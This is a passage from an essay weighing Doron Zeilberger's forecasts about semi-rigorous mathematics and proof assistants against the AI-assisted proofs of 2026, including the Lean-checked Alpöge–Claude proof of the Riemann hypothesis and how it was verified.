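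Zeilberger called the disproof "absolutely certain", but the paper's title is more accurate. A thousand terms cannot settle how a sequence behaves in the long run, and no known finite calculation could settle it here. In the terms of the 1993 essay, this was non-rigorous mathematics, since no one could put a price on making the result certain. In *Doron Zeilberger's Email Message to Yuri Tschinkel* (2012), Zeilberger blamed Rademacher's mistake on confusing "far away" with infinity. Someone who stops at N = 1,000 risks the same mistake, even with much better evidence.

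The conjecture was false. Drmota and Gerhold (2013), in *Disproof of a conjecture by Rademacher on partial fractions*, proved that the coefficient grows roughly like 1.07^N/N², multiplied by a wave with a period of about 31.96. In the long run each peak is about 8.81 times the one before. Cormac O'Sullivan had conjectured the exact formula in *On the partial fraction decomposition of the restricted partition generating function* (2014) and disproved Rademacher's conjecture independently, as *Zeros of the dilogarithm* (2015) recounts.

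The proof explains details that the numerical evidence had only suggested. Sills and Zeilberger had noticed that the peaks came one place early after N = 803, and called this "very meager" evidence of a drift. With a period of 31.96, the peaks should come one place earlier about every 25 cycles, or 800 terms. The growth factor in their data had reached only 8.09 because of the N² in the denominator, whose effect shrinks as N increases.

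In this case, a computer had discovered something about a problem that number theorists cared about, and no algorithm could prove it. The discovery was the kind of evidence Andrews had demanded, except that it was not an identity. But about two years after Sills and Zeilberger first posted their paper, a full proof appeared that used standard methods of analysis. The editors had rejected a true and interesting result, but mathematicians did not have to lower their standards to establish it.

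Near-certain results that nobody has bothered to prove rigorously are hard to find. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson could not think of an interesting theorem that relied on random sampling because the exact calculation was too slow, but his readers suggested two examples. In quantum computing, Panos Aliferis and Andrew Cross had used random sampling to estimate how much error certain codes tolerate, because there were too many combinations of faults to count. Paul Balister, Béla Bollobás and Mark Walters had reduced a problem about random networks to showing that a certain integral is large enough, and had estimated the integral by sampling. A rigorous method of calculating the integral exists but takes a great deal of computation. Their result fits Zeilberger's definition of semi-rigorous exactly, and Aaronson said he was basically as happy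 with such a step as with a huge exact computation.

Aaronson also suggested why there are so few. People who use a non-rigorous method may know when to trust it, but those who build on their work usually don't. If even one group in a field insists on proof, everything that group relies on has to be rigorous too.

### Whether deep theorems are beyond proof

Zeilberger also has a more ambitious argument that does not depend on finding examples. In *Opinion 189*, he attributes to Kurt Gödel the result that most short mathematical statements that can be proved or disproved have very long proofs. He argues that anything a person or even a machine can fully prove is therefore trivial. *Opinion 196* adds that people will know deep truths only with probability 1−ε, where ε is a small number.

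No computable formula, however fast it grows with n, gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement of n symbols. If one did, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

But the theorem shows only that some statements need very long proofs, not that most do, and it does not identify them. When Lorenzo Sauras asked for the reference, Zeilberger could not supply it. In December 2024 Sauras passed on an answer from the logician Matthias Baaz, who pointed to statements that a formal system contains no length-n proof of a contradiction. These are quick to write down and very long to prove, but logicians constructed them for that purpose. Number theorists and geometers mostly choose problems connected to things they already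 understand, which may well make short proofs more likely. Nobody has shown that Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has no short proof. The 2010 q-TSPP paper, which Zeilberger co-wrote, is more careful. It cites Gödel only to suggest that the q-TSPP theorem might have no short proof, and allows that it might have one.

Another problem is that Zeilberger changed what he meant by "trivial". In 1993 he used it for statements that a routine calculation can prove, so whether a statement was trivial was a matter of fact. In *Opinion 66* (2005) he defined a trivial problem as one that a human can solve, even if that human is Andrew Wiles, and a "semi-trivial" problem as one that only computers can solve. Under the 2005 definitions, no theorem proved by a human could count against him, because the human proof would make the theorem trivial.

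Testing the claim would require naming the deep statements in advance. Zeilberger came close to doing so when he listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that called for relaxed standards. Levent Alpöge and Claude gave a complete proof of it in November 2026, and Lean has checked every step.

### Computers as proof checkers

In *Proofs for a Price* (2024), the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli expects computers to make proof stricter, whereas Zeilberger expects them to make it unnecessary. Her argument starts from the mistakes people make when they check proofs. Alfred Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the gap in it. Vladimir Voevodsky, a 2002 Fields medalist, discovered in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false. De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that trained mathematicians accept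 as a proof but that might contain a serious error. She argues that, in practice, mathematicians believe theorems on the basis of simil-proofs.

In *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), Granville calls the picture of mathematics as an immutable structure built up from axioms an "undergraduate fantasy" in which professionals are complicit. Zeilberger thinks human checking is unreliable. He complained in *Opinion 112* (2010) that the *Annals of Mathematics* took years to accept Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, but only a couple of months to accept a human proof by Daniel Biss that turned out to be seriously flawed. According to De Toffoli, the twelve referees of Hales's proof ended up 99% sure. The *Annals* therefore published the proof with less certainty than the 0.99999 that Zeilberger imagined for Goldbach's conjecture.

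Hales responded by having a computer check everything. A proof assistant does this with a small program called the kernel, which contains a short list of rules. One rule allows B as a new line once there are proofs of A and of "A implies B". The user states the theorem in the formal language and then gives commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or to argue by induction. Other programs, which can be long and complicated and may contain bugs, turn these commands into detailed steps. The kernel checks every step and accepts it only if a rule allows it. A bug outside the kernel might prevent a valid proof from being accepted, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

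The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 uses little more than definitions. The system builds numbers from 0 with an operation "next", so 2 is next(next(0)). It defines addition by two equations, a + 0 = a and a + next(b) = next(a + b). Applying the second equation twice and then the first once turns 2 + 2 into next(next(2)), which is 4. Longer proofs work the same way, but they take many more steps and use a library of earlier theorems.

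How a proof was found doesn't affect the kernel's check, just as it doesn't affect the check of a WZ certificate. Zeilberger's best-known work and the proof assistants he dislikes therefore both separate finding a proof from checking it, and the search can be messy because the check is simple.

De Toffoli acknowledges two remaining doubts. The kernel, or the compiler that translates it for the machine, could contain a bug, although this is unlikely because the kernel is small and simple. The more serious danger is that the formal statement does not mean what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. The kernel cannot detect that mistake, so a person has to read the statement.

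De Toffoli ends with her own version of Zeilberger's imaginary abstract. In it, a paper from around 2050 announces a thoroughly checked proof of Goldbach's conjecture and adds that formal verification would cost $1 million. Her mathematicians still settle for near-certainty, but now about whether a proof is correct. She expects the price to fall until people are willing to pay it. Similar forecasts have been too optimistic about timing. Voevodsky thought that within a few years journals would accept only papers that came with a machine-checkable version, and De Toffoli grants that this may take much longer.

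### Zeilberger against Lean and Coq

Zeilberger objects to formal proof mainly because he thinks it wastes talent. In *Opinion 94* (2009) he told Hales to ignore the doubters, who would never be convinced anyway, and to work on open problems instead. He accepted that formal methods help to test software and that formal proofs of a few famous theorems were nice to have. Otherwise he wanted mathematicians to keep their usual standards or relax them, as long as they stated the level of rigor at the outset. Hales went ahead and finished the formal proof with his collaborators in 2014.

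In *Opinion 184* (2022), Zeilberger compared formalizing known proofs to Pig Latin, which is no fun after the first couple of times. He argued that Lean and Coq prolong a Greek habit of deducing everything from axioms, when computers should return mathematics to the older, algorithmic tradition of Babylon, India and China. He prefers computer algebra systems such as Maple, and the thought of Lean in undergraduate classes scared him. *Opinion 189* retells Richard Feynman's story about some young rabbis who asked him whether electricity was fire, because they wanted to know whether they could use it on the Sabbath. Zeilberger thinks mathematicians who use computers to write Euclidean proofs are, like the rabbis, uninterested in what the new science could do.

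The complaint that formalization wastes effort was a strong one in 2009. Aaronson, writing a decade later, also thought that it took a huge amount of time and gave almost no new insight. But De Toffoli describes a case in which formalization did give insight. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, worried that only he and his co-author Dustin Clausen had carefully read the proof of a theorem on which their new theory depended. He asked the mathematicians who work with Lean to check it, and they formalized most of the proof in six months. During the project Johan Commelin, one of its leaders, found a more elementary version of the argument, and Scholze finally understood why his own proof worked.

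Zeilberger's preference for Maple also has a weakness. He argued that well-tested programs are orders of magnitude more reliable than people. Rob Arthan, in *Feedback to Opinion 94*, agreed but replied that it matters how many orders of magnitude, and that the designers of Maple and Mathematica did not have this kind of assurance in mind. Mathematicians can also use both algorithms and axioms, by finding a certificate in Maple and checking it in Lean.

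Zeilberger gave up more than it seems when he conceded in August 2024 that De Toffoli was right about tomorrow. His 1993 essay was subtitled "Tomorrow's Semi-Rigorous Mathematical Culture", so tomorrow was when priced theorems were supposed to arrive. They were also the part of his forecast that an algorithm supported. He predicts that mathematicians will stop asking for proof at all the day after tomorrow, but his only support for this is the argument from proof length.

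## The two forecasts tested against the AI proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted on his personal website a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the last of the ten identities in Zeilberger's 1993 essay. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with four pages of remarks. Claude's attempts to write the argument in readable prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so Alpöge released the code without a prose version.

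DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof took about six weeks. By Alpöge's account, he already had a way of combining two ideas in a simpler setting, and he steered the search towards the matching setting for the zeta function. Claude then did most of the technical work. Their argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov relied on polynomials having zeros of high multiplicity, a property with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of constructions known as theta lifts. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X.

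### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody could read this proof, so its acceptance depended on software. Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled it before noon on the day of its release, which means that Lean processed every file without an error, and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon did the same a few hours later. But Lean is also a programming language, and a devious author could redefine a symbol so that the "Riemann hypothesis" became trivially true. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds:

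1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Two independent programs had compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the raw proof. For two of these checkers, formal proofs based on set theory guarantee that no invalid proof can pass.

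Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College published these criteria eight days before the announcement (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The certification covered only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude had also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. Rubinstein checked both results at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They depend on 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations, and their only unproved assumptions are Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original length, which six kernels also accepted.

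Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Rubinstein has attempted an explanation, but much work remains. His 265-page guide, drafted with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright.

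For a few hours, a human proof seemed close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript on the generalized Riemann hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for about twelve years without AI. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been examining it for months and that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reported that by November 25 Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing major revision. One key calculation may be wrong, readers reported that another inference fails, and the central theorem is still missing from the text. Masullo had wanted another year and knew that the draft contained many errors.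 Even so, the episode supports Zeilberger's low opinion of human checking.

### Thirty-two famous problems, but not Goldbach

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems that were resolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples can be easier to find than general proofs, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

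Computer scientists were also surprised. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the standard algorithm takes about n log n steps for n data points. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mentions a new algorithm that replaces the log n factor with (log n)^0.9999999999999. The saving is tiny, so he does not expect anyone to use it soon, but it shows that n log n was not the limit.

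Goldbach's conjecture, Zeilberger's original example of a priced theorem, still appears to be open, but the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis helps with it. In the 1920s G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that, if the hypothesis is true, no more than roughly √x of the even numbers up to x are exceptions to Goldbach. Their result now holds without that assumption, so at most around 10^50 of the even numbers up to 10^100 can fail, and a random one almost certainly satisfies the conjecture. This still doesn't give a probability that the conjecture itself is true.

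### How far machines have overtaken people

Machines now solve problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and they did so sooner than nearly everyone expected. DeepTech reports that a month before Alpöge's announcement, the Fields medalist Terence Tao still estimated that humans and AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis together around 2050. Zeilberger's dates look cautious in light of events, as do other people's.

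The largest body of evidence is OpenAI's release of October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372. OpenAI classed about 234 of those (63%) as fully solved, and within days had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) warns that successes mean little unless one knows how many attempts failed. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, which is an extraordinary rate for open problems.

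Zeilberger also predicted that machines would do mathematics without people, and the evidence for this is mixed. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes a method that needs no mathematics from the user, who gives a language model a link to an open problem, adds some encouragement and waits an hour or two. Anthropic tried something similar on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies worked for a day and a half, refereeing one another's work, while he sent messages such as "believe in yourself". They did not prove the hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, but they raised the proportion proven to lie there from 41.6% to at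 least 67.2%.

A number theorist, Levent Alpöge, directed the work on the full proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found it alone. That is a guess, because testing it would require a run without Alpöge, but Sumner's failed attempt makes it a reasonable one. A person also chose the problem in each of these cases.

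The evidence for machines is weakest on choosing questions and building theories. The models are certainly inventive, but in two prominent examples they worked with existing methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick of his own in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Just before the full Riemann proof, OpenAI's model had shown that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Connecting distant parts of the literature is a large share of good mathematics, and the models may now do it better than anyone, but none of these results clearly founds a new subject.

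Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, expect mathematicians to go on formulating questions and deciding which come first. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too, but they would still keep mathematicians because the aim is to expand human understanding, which a stock of theorems does not do by itself. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks no machine can decide what matters to people, however capable it becomes, and that "moving the goalposts" is part of a mathematician's job. He is right about values, but this doesn't contradict Zeilberger, who predicted that people's mathematics would be a pastime and never denied that they would keep their own tastes and pastimes.

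A better objection to Zeilberger's comparison with chess comes from djbinder. Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines are, but a theorem stays proved, so two number theorists can no longer race to be first to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### People programming, or people writing

Zeilberger had expected people to reach the great conjectures by extending their computer algebra packages, but no one wrote a package for the Riemann hypothesis. Instead, developers trained general language models, largely on human writing. Goldberg thinks a key reason for their success is that they have taken in the entire body of past mathematics, which no person can. For its result on the zeros, for example, Claude combined recent methods from several number theorists with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

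The AI proofs of 2026 drew on the human proofs that Zeilberger wanted mathematicians to stop producing. His argument in *Opinion 100* that mathematicians work by heuristics, which computers can learn, has held up better. Experiment also still has a role. While looking for the result on the zeros, Claude's copies wrote hundreds of Python scripts and tested their ideas against known zeros thousands of times.

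### Will only fifty professionals remain?

Goldberg thinks a new model can probably do in minutes what a doctoral student does in four years. That makes it hard to find a thesis problem, and universities judge young mathematicians by the problems they solve. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, collected 268 anonymous answers about this from students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters were losing motivation, according to DeepTech. Over half of those who used AI in their research did not like using it. About 17% of all respondents nevertheless paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, many because they feared falling behind.

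Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since. On the other hand, the questionnaire spread from one department, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. It also measures intentions, and many people who think about leaving a profession stay.

Zeilberger's forecast of some fifty remaining professionals is far from being met. Braverman puts the academic research community in the United States alone at roughly 8,000. Etingof and Gerovitch give practical reasons why such a number should fall slowly: universities need teachers, they change slowly, and donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, argues that mathematics will thrive because people need it to use AI safely and to keep control of their own decisions. Braverman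 similarly wants mathematically trained people throughout government and industry to guard against blind reliance on machines. These are good reasons to train mathematicians, but a society could act on them without paying thousands of mathematicians to prove theorems. In January 2026 Avigad was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics, which suggests caution about any forecast here.

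### Complete proofs that nobody understands

The forecast about rigor has done much worse. Mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for generations on excellent evidence, yet when a proof appeared, they spent the next day checking it every way they could. By Avigad's count, 235 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release have at least a partial Lean formalization. In September Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in October the company Axiom announced a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages.

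Mathematicians also have a practical reason to want a certificate. When the Riemann proof appeared, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a certificate, while several without one had failed. Mathematicians can hardly check so many new proofs by hand. All this closely fits De Toffoli's expectation that computers would make proof stricter.

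Zeilberger's position is still defensible. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean certificate, which leaves more than 200 problems where readers must trust the written proof or check it themselves. According to Torres's summary, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance of the code does not verify the written argument.

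History also offers him some support. Aaronson quotes Riemann's remark of 1859 that his hypothesis was "very probable" and that he could do without a proof for his immediate purpose. Later number theorists proved many theorems that assumed the hypothesis. Those theorems resemble what Zeilberger described in 1993, except that they came without an estimate of what a full proof would cost. But number theorists stated the assumption every time, and mathematicians kept looking for a proof although hardly any of them doubted the hypothesis.

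Accepting an unintelligible proof also does not mean giving up rigor. Every step of Alpöge's proof follows from the axioms, and more independent programs have confirmed this than have checked almost any human proof. Zeilberger expected mathematicians to sacrifice certainty so that they could learn more, but in this case they became certain of the result without yet learning why it is true.

### The price of certainty in 2026

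Zeilberger based his forecast about rigor on cost, and some costs are now on record. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Work | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro; very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 |
| Claude's result on 67.2% of the zeros | 31 million output tokens in two sessions |
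| Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days |
| Riemann proof | About six weeks; no public figure in money or tokens seems to exist |
| Checking the 76,000-line Riemann proof with six kernels | 5 hours |

The dollar figures are a rough estimate by Leech and colleagues, and they exclude failed attempts. OpenAI's model tried about 26 problems for every result with a complete Lean certificate. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, and the estimate includes writing the Lean code, each certified result cost between roughly $2,600 and $26,000. The true figure could be well outside that range, but the estimate would have to be several hundred times too low to reach the half-joking $10 million price in the 2008 q-TSPP paper.

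Zeilberger was right that, at any given moment, harder theorems cost more. OpenAI's result about zeros above 7/8 did not come from its standard procedure, and the Riemann hypothesis took weeks of an expert's time. He expected these costs to lead mathematicians to leave proofs unfinished, but the cost of a complete proof fell so fast that problems no one could solve in 2025 were solvable a year later. Understanding the proofs has not become easier for people at anything like the same rate. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas in Alpöge's 17 million lines.
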